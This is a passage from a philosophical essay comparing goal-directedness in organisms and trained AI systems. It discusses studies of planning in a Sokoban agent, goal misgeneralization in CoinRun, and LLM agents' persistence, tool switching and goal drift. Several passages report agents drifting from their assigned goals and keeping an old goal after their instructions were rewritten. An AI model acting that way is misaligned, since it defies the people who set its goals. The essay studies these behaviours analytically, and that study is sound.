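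In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, the philosopher Leonard Dung describes agency as having five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, the power to affect the world, planning, and acting for reasons. In the minimal sense, a system is goal-directed if there are states it aims for in many kinds of situation and seeks to maintain when something disturbs it. These are plasticity and persistence under other names. Dung follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in holding that a system has a goal when attributing the goal helps people predict, understand or control what it does, so "aims for" doesn't imply a mental state here. All organisms qualify, including bacteria, and so does a chess program whose next move an opponent can predict by supposing that it is trying to capture the queen. A pocket calculator doesn't qualify, because it doesn't keep seeking or maintaining any state.

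Dung adds that the best way to predict a large language model is to attribute to it the goal of predicting text accurately. This is hard to reconcile with the verdict on the calculator. Given a passage, a language model outputs probabilities for the next piece of text and stops, just as a calculator outputs a sum and stops. Assuming that a calculator will add correctly helps us anticipate its output just as much as assuming that a language model will predict well. The calculator fails because it has nothing to return to after a disturbance, and a language model that runs only once fails for the same reason.

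*Why Experts Can't Agree on Whether AI Has a Mind* (Pillay, 2026) reports that Michael Levin finds it useful to say that plants and AIs both have minds. Levin once told a group of spiritually minded engineers in India that cells show a degree of intelligence, and they loved the idea. When he said the same of computers, some objected that "dumb machines" could not be intelligent, and he later received angry emails. The parity argument applies to anyone who accepts the claim about cells but rejects it for computers. They may be right, but they need to name a relevant difference between the two.

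One possible difference is a clearly differentiated self. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith told Pillay that a single-celled organism would have a mind in a minimal sense, but a plant probably would not, because it has no such self. This condition doesn't exclude machines as such, but AI systems with unclear boundaries might not meet it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that superhuman AI could wipe out humanity, start even lower on the scale. In *The Road to Wanting*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call behaviour "wantlike" if it steers robustly toward a particular outcome, and they apply the word to amoebas and thermostats. A rock rolling downhill doesn't qualify, but it would if it kept changing course to avoid getting stuck in ravines. By this criterion, James's frog also qualifies when it swims out from under the jar.

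Yudkowsky and Soares hold that wantlike behaviour comes in degrees. A thermostat does not predict, compare alternatives or learn, so if its thermometer sticks at 67 °F, it runs the heater forever. They place some animals only slightly above a thermostat. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre watched a digger wasp leave a cricket at the entrance to her burrow while she inspected the inside. Each time he pulled the cricket away, she dragged it back and inspected the burrow again, and this happened forty times. In another colony, a wasp stopped inspecting after two or three repetitions and took the cricket straight in.

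The computer scientist Lance Fortnow rejects this way of talking in *Computers Don't Want* (2025). He argues that a computer follows simple instructions, and that people shouldn't mistake their inability to understand a complicated program for evidence that it has desires. If an AI seems to pursue goals, this is "a property of its training and not evidence of independent agency". That may be a good reason to doubt that AI systems want things, but it doesn't answer the parity argument. Training explains where an AI's behaviour came from, as natural selection explains where chemotaxis came from, but the behaviour exists in both cases. And if following rules excluded having goals, bacteria would have no goals either, since their chemistry also follows rules.

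### Persistence on a grid

Game-playing agents are the simplest AI systems to test. Many learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program acts in an environment, a formula gives it a numerical reward, and training makes it more likely to repeat actions that led to more reward. Such an agent receives the new state of the game after every move, so it can respond to a disturbance while it runs.

Suppose that an agent walks over an open grid toward a marked square, one step up, down, left or right at a time. Lee and McShea's persistence formula compares its share of good moves with R, the share that chance alone would produce, and R depends on where the agent stands. If the goal lies diagonally away, two of the four moves bring the agent closer, so R is 0.5. If the goal is in the same row or column, only one does, so R is 0.25. The following numbers are invented. From squares diagonal to the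 goal, the agent makes 1,000 moves, of which 940 are good. From squares in line with the goal, it makes 200 moves, of which 170 are good. Then

P (diagonal) = (0.94 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.88

P (in line) = (0.85 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.80

*E. coli* scored about 0.04. The settings differ too much for a fair comparison, but a critic who accepts that the bacterium is persistent could hardly deny that an agent with scores like these is too.

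An experimenter could also disturb the agent by replacing one move in five with a random one. On the diagonal squares, the share of good moves would fall to 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.852, and persistence to 0.70. If the agent is responding to its position, its own moves will be as good as before, so the random moves will account for the whole drop. An agent that had only memorised a list of moves would do worse, because after one random step it would carry out the rest of the list from the wrong square.

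The formula has to measure distance along the shortest open path. If the experimenter measures it in a straight line, several of the moves an agent makes to get around a wall count as bad, and Romeo would score lower for the behaviour that James admired.

### Plans inside a Sokoban player

We can't tell from a high persistence score how an agent finds its way. Researchers have studied the internal workings of an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent learned from reward alone, and its designers gave it no explicit model of the game to look ahead with.

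In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) asked whether an agent trained on box-pushing puzzles had learned to plan without being designed to. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity, to predict whether the agent would later push a box off each square, and in which direction. These probes did far better than similar ones given only the board, and the predicted pushes usually joined up into routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move, the decoded plans became more accurate. In some puzzles, the agent began with an obvious route that turned out to be blocked, and replaced it with a longer one. It also adapted its plans when walls appeared or disappeared.

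A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues altered the plans directly. They built puzzles with a short route and a long one, then altered the network's activity by adding patterns that represented "never step here" along the short route and the first step of the long one. The agent then took the long route in 90 to 99 percent of trials, depending on which layer of the network they altered. Random patterns of similar strength produced this result only about 30 percent of the time. Steering a box along a longer route worked in 56 to 81 percent of trials. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) extends this work by reconstructing much of the mechanism that builds the plans.

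This resembles the experiment in which Durant and colleagues changed how many heads a planarian regrew by changing its voltage pattern. But the intervention in the worm changed the end state, whereas the Sokoban agent still tried to get the boxes onto the targets, only by a different route. As far as these experiments show, nobody can make the agent do the opposite without retraining it, so it doesn't have a resettable target.

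The distinction matters for a proposal in *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, an abstract that covers organisms and AI systems in one framework. The proposal is to use interventions to tell whether a system merely appears to have a goal or has a mechanism that stores information about one. Bush and colleagues found a mechanism that stores a plan. Their experiments don't show whether the network stores the goal separately, or whether the goal exists only in the way the network builds its plans.

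The agent also lacks means-variability in the strict sense. It can abandon a route before trying it, which no bacterium can do, but taking a longer route is not a different kind of means, and the agent can move a box only by pushing it.

### The runner that passed the coin

An older experiment shows how easily an observer can mistake an agent's goal. In the video game CoinRun, a figure starts at the left of a level and must dodge enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that when the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

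The agent still picked up many coins, because they lay in its path. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a later version of the experiment, in which the trained agent collected the moved coin in 59 percent of levels and a baseline agent in 55.5 percent. The coin may have attracted the trained agent slightly, or the agent may just have been better at avoiding monsters and lava. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024) found evidence for the second explanation, since the agent's internal state did not seem to represent the coin at all. In one level, the agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin visible behind it.

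*E. coli* makes a similar mistake when it climbs toward MeAsp, which it can't use as food. In both cases, experimenters separated two things that had usually gone together, and the behaviour followed the one that brought no benefit. The CoinRun agent did so even as it ran past the coin. An observer can call either one a mistake only by looking beyond present behaviour, to the evolutionary history of the receptor or to the reward formula. The CoinRun result also counts against Dung's suggestion that we can fruitfully interpret reinforcement learning systems as having the goal of maximising reward, because this agent had learned to reach the place where reward used to be.

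More varied training changes the result. According to *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins placed anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level later found coins anywhere in the level. The earlier agent never had to distinguish the coin from the end of the level during training, because going right led to both.

Even the agent that ignored the coin was goal-directed by a liberal criterion, since it reached the right-hand end of many levels despite the obstacles. If it learned only to keep moving right, however, it lacked the kind of final condition that Rosenblueth and colleagues required. A bacterium following a gradient also lacks one.

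### Language agents among blocks and mazes

A language agent is a large language model that a program runs in a loop. The program gives the model a goal and a record of what has happened so far, and the model writes its next action. The program then carries out the action, adds the result to the record and runs the model again, which gives the model feedback it would not get in a single run.

Such agents have improved quickly. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the length of tasks models can complete half the time has doubled about every seven months since 2019. By late 2026, the strongest agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Controlled studies take time and mostly use older models, so their scores probably understate what current agents can do.

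Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to separate a model's commitment to a goal from its ability to reach it. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

GD = (actual result − random result)/(best result within the model's abilities − random result)

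This has the same form as Lee and McShea's persistence formula, except that the top of the scale is the best this system could do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that random choices produce towers averaging 15 cm, the model's towers average 16.5 cm, and they would average 17.5 cm if it measured its blocks as carefully as it can. Its score is then (16.5 − 15)/(17.5 − 15) = 0.6.

The tasks involved three to five simulated blocks. In one, the model had to build the tallest possible tower of two blocks. Its measurements were often off by several millimetres, but it could repeat them any number of times. In another, it had to build two towers of nearly equal height while the program replaced a fifth of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserted irrelevant passages from Wikipedia. Everitt and colleagues estimated each model's abilities by testing it separately on parts of the task.

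Most of the eight models, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, performed below their abilities. They measured a block many times when that was the whole task, but fewer times when it was only the first step of a larger one. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers without taking them. The best performers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, came close to a full score. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its performance somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter worsened it.

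Another task tested persistence more directly. Everitt and colleagues asked models to build a tower of fifteen blocks and made it collapse partway through, so the model had to rebuild it or give up. Apart from the Gemini models, the models that scored higher on the main tasks were also more likely to rebuild.

A thermostat would get a full score on this measure because it always uses all of its small ability, so the measure can't show that language agents are less goal-directed than bacteria. Everitt and colleagues also point out that they tested only the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained the models to keep answers short or finish promptly, and a model that stops measuring early may be following that training.

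*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the language model GPT-OSS-20B in mazes much like the grid above. The model saw the whole maze as text and chose one step at a time. On open grids, every move was the best available, which gives a persistence of 1. In mazes with no loops, 66.6 percent of its moves were. Only one move in four there leads closer to the goal, so persistence was about (0.666 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.55.

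The agent was plastic too. Arghal and colleagues rotated and reflected the mazes and swapped the start with the goal, and none of these changes made a significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent always fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, the agent still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs. Where two equally short routes led to the goal and one contained a useless key, it picked up the key in 67 percent of runs. It also reached the goal slightly less often than in the same maze without the key.

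The useless key was a decoy, like MeAsp. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the prompt didn't fully override this. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, gives such sensitivity to irrelevant features as a reason to be cautious about attributing agency to language models. On Ward's account, a system has agency to the extent that it adapts robustly across a range of general environments to achieve coherent goals. A chess program adapts well but only at chess, while a language model works almost anywhere but may change course for arbitrary reasons. The bacterium does no better by this stricter standard, because it has a narrow range and also follows decoys.

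Arghal and colleagues also used probes to decode rough maps of the maze from the model's activity. On average, 58 percent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the decoded map, so many errors may reflect an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. Some of this agreement is due to chance, because a wrong move can easily be right on a slightly different map. The evidence that the model uses its map is weaker than the evidence about plans in the Sokoban player. The model's moves didn't change when Arghal and colleagues altered its activity in a single layer, only when they altered all layers at once.

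### When a tool fails

Language agents have a better chance than most game-playing agents of passing the test of means-variability because they can act in more ways, such as searching the web, running programs and calling other software.

In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents switch tools when one stops working. They wrote 400 everyday tasks, such as finding the price of a share in euros, and supplied simulated tools for them. Then they made one tool return either an error message or a plausible but wrong result. Some failures went away if the agent tried again, and others were permanent. In three quarters of the tasks, another tool or series of tools could do the same job. In the rest there was no alternative, so the right response to a permanent failure was to stop.

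When nothing failed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77 percent of the tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro 71 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro 70 percent. When a tool failed permanently with an error message, they completed 27, 30 and 35 percent respectively. When a tool kept returning wrong results without an error message, Claude completed 6 percent and Gemini 9 percent, usually because the agents relied on the false output, as a thermostat with a stuck thermometer does.

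A prompt that drew attention to possible failures raised the scores a great deal, to between 40 and 47 percent for permanent error messages. For permanent silent failures, scores rose to 25 percent for Claude and 34 percent for Gemini. The models were the same, so they already had much of the necessary ability but had not been using it. Everitt and colleagues set out to measure this kind of shortfall.

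Despite the low scores, this is better evidence of means-variability than *Stentor* provides, because it ties the change of means to the failure. In many of Zhu and colleagues' tasks, an agent could succeed only by changing tools after a failure, and an identical task without a failure served as a comparison. The alternatives also varied between tasks rather than coming from a short, fixed list, since two tasks shared on average only a few percent of their tools. In the simplest tasks, the agent only had to replace one price service with another, which is arguably no more impressive than a back-up heater turning on, but in others it had to replace a whole series of steps with a different one.

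### Goals that arrive in the prompt

Changing a language agent's goal is as easy as changing the text that states it. Menon and colleagues used a simulated hedge fund in which the agent's instructions were either to maximise profit or to minimise the emissions of the companies it invested in. The two goals conflicted, and news and messages from colleagues pressed the agent toward the one it didn't have. Menon and colleagues measured its drift from the goal as

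drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that fit the goal − money in stocks that don't)/total

An agent with 80 percent of its money in stocks that fit the goal has a drift of 0.2. In the original experiment, reported in *Technical Report* (2025), every agent drifted under pressure. In Menon and colleagues' 2026 version, only the older GPT-4o-mini drifted, while all the newer models stayed at almost exactly zero for 30 steps.

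They then tested whether they could reset the target. An agent pursued profit for 15 steps, then they rewrote its original instructions to ask for low emissions. The GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, although the version of Claude that reasons at length before acting usually switched. The instructions no longer contained the old goal, but the text still included a record of the agent's earlier trades, and some models apparently took their goal from that record.

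Another experiment supports this explanation. When newer models took over from a GPT-4o-mini agent that had already drifted, several continued its drift even though they had resisted direct pressure. Only GPT-5.1 recovered reliably across the different versions of this test. A language agent that resists outside pressure can thus still be influenced by a record of what appear to be its own past actions.

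The same model will seek profit or low emissions depending on a few lines of text. Thermostats and planarians can also be reset, so this alone doesn't support some people's conclusion that the model has no goals of its own. A better reason for doubt is that the target may not belong to the model. If the system is only the model, its target is outside it, in the prompt, just as the temperature that cooling coffee approaches is set by the room. If the system includes the prompt, it contains its target, as a thermostat does.

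One could also say that the model has a single goal, to do what the text asks, and that profit and low emissions are only means to it. The balance of root and shoot in plants raised the same ambiguity, but in language models it can be tested with contradictory instructions. When Menon and colleagues gave one goal in the original instructions and the opposite goal in a later message, GPT-5.1 followed the original instructions every time, while several other models usually followed the later message. If these models share the goal of doing what the text asks, they differ in which part of the text they follow.

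### The model, the loop or the character

Replacing one part of a language agent at a time can help show which part has the goal. Menon and colleagues in effect did this with the instructions and the model. Most agents changed goals when the researchers rewrote the instructions but kept the model. When they gave the existing text to GPT-5.1, it took up the stated goal even though another model had made all the earlier trades. Both results suggest that the particular goal belongs to the running loop, including its text, and not to the model. The model still matters, since training gave it habits such as picking up keys, and some models hold to a stated goal much better than others.

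*AI Wellbeing* (2025) compares the model in a language agent to a cerebral cortex that does most of the processing. It describes the rest of the agent as files that record beliefs, desires, plans and observations, and a program that passes these files to the model. Its example is Smallville, a simulated town where each inhabitant has a written backstory with an occupation, relationships and goals.

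Attributing goals to such a loop as a whole is no stranger than attributing them to a whole thermostat or planarian. But a language agent's boundary is much less clear than a planarian's, because the record can grow, other programs can add to it, and one copy of the model can serve many agents with conflicting goals.

Role-playing adds another candidate. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) instructs a model to play a character with a private social goal and to pursue that goal in keeping with the character's traits. The character may leave the conversation after achieving the goal, or because it is uncomfortable or has lost patience. In *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025), one small model plays Dungeons and Dragons characters motivated by wealth, safety, exploration or speed, and each character must find the way out of a maze.

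Suppose an AI system is asked to portray an impatient person, and the character walks out of a negotiation before getting what it wanted. The character seems to lack persistence, but the system as a whole has performed its role well. An observer therefore has to choose whether to judge the behaviour against the character's goal or the system's role before measuring anything.

Ordinary chatbots have this problem too. As Pillay notes, companies train them to play the part of a helpful assistant, and Anthropic has written that even the people who shape its assistant don't fully know who it is. Pillay also suggests that if such a system has a mind in a minimal sense, that mind exists only briefly, each time the system computes an answer. To persist, it would need something that lasts from one computation to the next, and in a language agent that is mainly the text.

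The flexibility criteria apply best to the loop, because it receives the results of its actions and is what an experimenter disturbs by making a tower fall or a tool fail. A bare model that runs once cannot recover from a disturbance. The character matters when an observer wants to know which goal the loop is pursuing, but the character has no separate machinery for pursuing it.

### What trained systems pass

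Game-playing agents and language agents both pass the persistence test. Arghal and colleagues' agent still had a persistence of about 0.55 in the hardest mazes, and most newer agents in the trading simulation withstood pressure throughout the experiment. But a misleading record can redirect an agent that resists all other pressure, which is an unusual weakness.

Both kinds of system are also plastic within the range their training prepared them for. The Sokoban player handles many arrangements of boxes and walls, and the language model solves a maze equally well in any orientation. The CoinRun agent reaches the end of many levels, and its failure to collect the coin is evidence about which goal it pursues rather than evidence that it has none.

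Game-playing agents and language agents differ in means-variability. The game-playing agents here change their routes but have no other kind of means. Language agents switch to different tools after a failure, which puts them ahead of *Stentor*, but they do so unreliably and often miss failures that produce no error message.

Language agents have targets that are easier to reset than those of any other system considered so far, as long as the prompt counts as part of the agent. Unlike a planarian's voltage pattern, a prompt can state almost any goal. The Sokoban and CoinRun agents must be retrained to pursue a different goal.

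The parity argument therefore succeeds for game-playing agents and for language agents running in a loop. Someone who calls *E. coli* goal-directed because it is persistent and plastic has no behavioural reason to deny that these agents are goal-directed too. The argument fails for a language model that answers once and stops, even if it writes well about goals.

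## Conditions proposed to separate organisms from trained systems

Someone can accept that some AI systems are as persistent and plastic as bacteria and still hold that only organisms have goals, or that only organisms are agents. They then need to distinguish organisms from AI systems by something other than behaviour. Philosophers and biologists have proposed conditions based on a system's history, its need to keep itself alive, the source of its guidance and the way it learns. Not all of them were trying to reserve goals or agency for organisms, and one of the conditions favours machines.

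### A history of natural selection

In *Biological agency*, James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne recognise two kinds of goal-directedness. The biological kind is adaptation. An organism seeks food or a mate in this sense if natural selection favoured such behaviour because its outcome helped earlier organisms, or their relatives, to survive and reproduce. The cognitive kind requires a mental representation of the goal, which only some animals with complex nervous systems have. DiFrisco and Gawne find nothing else shared by yeast, ferns and mammals that would need the name "agency".

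They also deny that persistence and plasticity are enough to identify a goal. Animals die whatever their starting point and despite many disturbances, but a biologist learns nothing from calling death their goal. A history of selection identifies goals better, and it also accounts for mistakes. Some insects lay their eggs on car bonnets and panes of glass, apparently because they mistake these surfaces for water. Their behaviour leads them to the car, but this is a mistake because selection favoured laying eggs in water. *E. coli* makes the same kind of mistake when it swims toward MeAsp, and Fulda's account of agency has trouble explaining why this is a mistake.

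Our own sense of what is good for an animal cannot reliably replace this history. Males of the small marsupial *Antechinus* mate so frantically in the breeding season that they become anaemic, bleed internally and soon die, while males that researchers keep from mating live longer. We can tell whether the frantic mating is adaptive only by comparing how many offspring males leave.

A condition that requires a history of natural selection includes bacteria, plants and the mechanisms that heal wounds. It excludes every trained AI system, since none descends from ancestors that natural selection favoured. However, training does for an AI system much of what selection does for an organism. Both processes retain what did well by some measure, without foresight, and both explain why a mechanism exists but not how it works. Selection changes how common variants are in a population, while training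 usually adjusts one network repeatedly, but it is hard to see why this difference should decide whether the result has a goal.

People also choose the score that training optimizes, whereas natural selection has no such chooser. Soto and Sonnenschein (2025) conclude in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?* that any agency a machine seems to have is really that of the humans who made it. But shepherds chose which dogs to breed, and a sheepdog rounding up sheep still pursues its own goal rather than that of the shepherds who bred its ancestors a century ago.

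If training counts as a kind of selection, the condition no longer excludes AI systems, but it may change which goals they count as having. The CoinRun agent's goal was the end of the level by a liberal criterion, whereas by its training history the goal was the coin, and the agent ran past it by mistake, like an insect that lays its eggs on a car. But that history is ambiguous, because going right led to both the coin and the end of the level throughout training. The insects' history is ambiguous in the same way, because selection favoured laying eggs in water and laying them on shiny surfaces equally until there were cars.

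A language agent's goal is harder to trace to training. Training made the models in Menon and colleagues' experiment follow instructions, but the prompt gave them the goal of cutting the simulated hedge fund's emissions. Animals can acquire goals in a similar way. Natural selection explains why a duckling follows the first large moving thing it sees, but to explain why a particular duckling follows a man, we also have to know what it saw when it hatched.

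### Whether an explanation removes the goal

DiFrisco and Gawne conclude that agency explains nothing that mechanisms don't already explain, though they do not conclude that organisms have no goals. We can't predict which wounds will fail to heal from the claim that the organism pursues healing, but we can from research on clotting, inflammation and cell division. Similarly, one could say that *E. coli* decides to switch from digesting glucose to digesting lactose when glucose runs low and lactose is available, but two regulatory proteins that respond to the sugars explain the switch. Some chemical mixtures also switch between patterns, and nobody calls that a decision.

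The science writer Philip Ball disagrees. In *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, he applies the argument to hunger. Animals feel hungry because hunger helped their ancestors survive, but this doesn't make hunger less real, or explain how the brain produces it or what a hungry animal will do. A fox that sees a hare may chase it, save its strength or stay with its cubs. Each response could be adaptive, so we can't predict which one to expect just from knowing that foxes are adapted to hunt. In Ball's view, evolution gives organisms their goals, just as it gives them their shape, and agency is a phenomenon with its own mechanisms, much as melting is a real change even though it consists of molecules breaking their bonds.

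Ball is right that explaining where a goal came from doesn't remove it. The two sides are also closer than they appear, because DiFrisco and Gawne mainly attack the strong claim that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain agency, which Ball doesn't defend. But one of Ball's examples shows why they worry about the word "agency". Ball compares a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, to a fox chasing a hare, and mentions feedback between its sensing and its movement. Phages can't propel themselves and drift until they bump into a host, so the pursuit is only an observer's interpretation.

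DiFrisco and Gawne also object to the idea that bacteria must have a little agency because humans have a lot and evolution is gradual. They point out that the wingless ancestors of birds could not fly even a little. This is a fair warning against inferring bacterial agency from human agency, but it doesn't show that bacteria lack agency. We can tell that those ancestors couldn't fly because we know what flying is, whereas the definition of agency is still disputed.

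Ball's argument about hunger applies equally to training. A history of selection may help identify a system's goal and when it has made a mistake, but it doesn't show that a trained system has no goal.

### Having to keep oneself in existence

A sheepdog also differs from a game-playing program in that it must eat, drink and avoid injury to survive. According to *Naturalizing relevance realization*, goals come from this need. A living cell makes the enzymes and membranes it consists of, and these parts maintain the conditions in which the cell can make more of them. Biologists and philosophers call this mutual dependence organisational closure, and Fulda describes the theory of agency built on it as constitutive. On this theory, an organism's most basic goal is to keep producing itself, and it has a reason to act because it can die.

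All organisms, including bacteria and plants, meet this condition. A candle flame or a hurricane keeps itself going for a while but doesn't make its own parts in the required sense, so it doesn't meet the condition. Programs don't meet it either, because they have only the purposes people give them.

*Naturalizing relevance realization* supports the condition with an argument about relevance. An organism's surroundings have endlessly many features, and it must pick out the ones that matter to its needs before it can solve any problem. A program works within a frame that someone else supplied. This is hard to defend as a claim about behaviour, because language agents often turn a vague request into a definite task and choose for themselves which files and tools to look at. The argument allows that programs can imitate the selection of what is relevant, so its proponents can accept everything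 that language agents do and still deny them goals. But they can do so only on the ground that the agents have nothing at stake, which assumes the condition the argument was meant to support.

In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama apply self-maintenance to behaviour as well as metabolism. They compare a habit to a riverbed, which channels the water while the water cuts it deeper. In their account, an animal's habits form a network in which each depends on others, and the animal's goals connect particular movements to the upkeep of the whole network. They allow that artefacts can be goal-directed toward ends that people set, but deny that artefacts are genuinely purposeful.

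On one account, genuine purpose requires that the goal shape the behaviour from the start and that the agent be able to compensate for disturbances and try other strategies. The most important requirement concerns what the agent does after it succeeds or fails. After success it must move on to something connected with its other goals, and after failure it must adjust, try something else or give up in a way that affects what it does next. A robot that halts when its task is done may simply have reached the end of its instructions, in which case neither success nor failure makes any difference to it.

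Language agents can do most of what is on this list. They respond to a goal in the prompt, change tools after a failure and sometimes abandon an impossible task for another. Several of Menon and colleagues' agents even showed something like a habit, continuing a pattern of trading because it was in their record. But the record supports only the next few trades, and there is no wider network of habits that would collapse if the agent failed. Barandiaran and Rama's account requires such a network, so it excludes language agents.

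Their version may also exclude organisms that the metabolic version includes, because they tie behavioural goals to nerves, muscles and reversible movement, which bacteria and plants don't have. A bacterium would still have to maintain its metabolism, but climbing a gradient would not be purposeful by their definition.

### A tissue, a worker and a robot

Self-maintenance is an awkward condition to apply to a regenerating tissue because the tissue builds something larger than itself. In *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, Bourrat and Barron (2026) offer a helpful test, which is whether something could maintain itself and reproduce if it were moved to a random place in its normal environment. Free-living cells and most organisms could. A human gene couldn't, because it depends on other parts of the cell to copy it, and most organs and tissues couldn't either,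 because surgeons would have to reconnect them to blood vessels. Bourrat and Barron treat anything that passes as only a candidate for having goals. They think the apparent goal of a part that fails the test belongs to the larger system it serves.

A salamander's blastema does poorly on this test because it can grow on another stump only if the host supplies it with blood. A fragment of a planarian does far better, since it can become a whole worm and eventually divide. Yet both regrow missing parts, and the test separates them by how they stay alive, not by how flexibly they rebuild. Someone who thinks the blastema has the goal of making a hand will not see its need for blood as a reason to change their mind.

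A sterile worker ant raises the opposite difficulty. She makes her own cells and can perish, so she has organisational closure, but she can't reproduce, and much of what she does feeds or protects others. A honeybee worker usually dies after stinging a mammal. If all goals served self-maintenance, her stinging would have no goal or would be a mistake. Stinging could still serve self-maintenance if the colony is what maintains itself, and Bourrat and Barron count many insect colonies as candidates, since beekeepers can move a whole hive and it will thrive. But the *Antechinus* male has no colony. He pursues mates at the cost of his life, and natural selection explains that much better than self-maintenance does.

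A defender could say that self-maintenance makes an animal capable of having goals, although particular goals may work against it. That is more plausible, but the defender must then give up the idea that a goal is always a means of staying in existence. It also becomes less clear why a system that doesn't need to maintain itself couldn't have goals that serve some other end.

A cleaning robot that monitors its battery and returns to its dock before it runs out of charge may or may not meet the condition, depending on how we define self-maintenance. *Discovering sensorimotor agency in cellular automata using diversity search* defines it as a structure's ability to change its interactions with its surroundings so as to preserve its integrity. The robot arguably has that ability. But the paper also defines an autopoietic system, a term from the biologists Maturana and Varela, as one that produces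 and maintains itself by creating its own parts. The robot isn't autopoietic, because it doesn't make its own battery or wheels.

The permanence of failure seems a poor way to separate bacteria from robots. A person can recharge a robot a month after it stops, whereas a dead bacterium stays dead, so the robot may seem to have less at stake. But some bacteria form spores that are almost inactive for years and then revive. An engineer could also make the robot's failure permanent by storing everything it has learned in memory that is erased when the power fails. The robot would then have something to lose, but it would be strange if changing a memory chip had given it its first goal.

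The strict definition avoids that result by requiring the robot to make its own parts. But this raises the question of why making its own parts should matter to whether its return to the dock is goal-directed. Organisational closure distinguishes every known organism from every current AI system, and it may well matter to whether anything is good or bad for a system, but it has much less to do with whether the system pursues an end.

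### Guidance from inside

In *Agency as Internal Control*, Gunnar Babcock and Daniel McShea distinguish agents from systems that merely have goals. They start from their theory that a goal-directed thing moves within a larger physical structure, or field, that guides it. A dung beetle, for example, walks straight away from the dung pile, over stones and through grass, because it uses polarised light from the sky to tell which way it is heading. When researchers fitted beetles with small shields that hid the sky, the beetles could no longer find their way, because although their brains still worked, nothing inside them carried the information they needed.

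According to Babcock and McShea, a system is an agent to the extent that the fields guiding it are inside it. They compare two swimmers who move away from a beach. A current drags one out, while the other swims out to escape noisy children. Both movements are goal-directed on their theory, but only the second swimmer is acting as an agent, because the muscles are controlled by brain states that correspond to wanting quiet. Here one thing controls another if changes in the first reliably show up in the second. Someone who throws dice causes the result but doesn't control it, because changes in the thrower's intentions don't reliably change the number.

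On this account, agency comes in degrees and isn't limited to living things. A rock falling down a well has a goal in a minimal sense but almost no agency, because it has no inner structure to control. A hurricane has some agency, because its large rotating winds direct the smaller eye and eye wall inside it. Animals have more agency than bacteria because they have more levels of control and more control systems side by side.

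A sunflower turning toward the sun is Babcock and McShea's standard example of guidance from outside, although they think sunflowers may also be agents. Young sunflowers are also guided from within, which supports the idea that they may be agents. They turn back to face east during the night, when there is no sunlight to follow, and an internal daily clock helps to time the movement.

Babcock and McShea's account departs furthest from other theories in its treatment of bacteria. They argue that a cell in a gradient has less agency than one wandering aimlessly in a uniform broth, because its surroundings partly control where it goes. They accept this result, though the freer cell may starve, and add that organisms do best with a moderate amount of agency, giving up some of it to find their way.

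An obvious objection is that a cell must itself act to use guidance. The gradient would not move a dead cell up the channel, and a living cell follows it only with its own receptors and motors. Babcock and McShea can reply that the gradient's direction still reliably affects the cell's direction. It does, but Lee and McShea's data show that the effect on each half-second move is very small. By Babcock and McShea's measure of control, the bacterium in a gradient loses hardly any of its agency, and the amount it loses depends on how long one watches.

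On this account, a language model's prompt seems to play the part of the gradient. When Menon and colleagues rewrote the models' instructions, some models changed goals, so the instructions controlled them. The others weren't necessarily freer, since the record of earlier trades may have controlled them instead. How much agency this leaves depends on whether the text counts as part of the agent. The model alone has little control over its own direction, whereas the whole running loop directs itself, although a person wrote the goal.

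Babcock and McShea meet the same problem with ants. They suggest that for many behaviours the colony may be the agent and the single ant mainly a part of it, and they accept that agency is uncertain where boundaries are. With language agents, however, almost everything depends on where the boundary is drawn. The theory may also not apply to language agents at all, because its fields are physical structures that surround what they guide, while a prompt is data in a computer's memory and doesn't surround the model. The layers of a network can't simply be counted as levels either, because they pass results along in sequence and are not nested.

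Tissues fit the theory better. The voltage pattern in a planarian runs the length of the body and guides the much smaller cells within it, so the cells follow a field outside them while the worm as a whole guides itself. Internal control therefore helps decide which living thing a goal belongs to, but it doesn't separate organisms from machines, and Babcock and McShea don't intend it to.

### Learning what an output leads to

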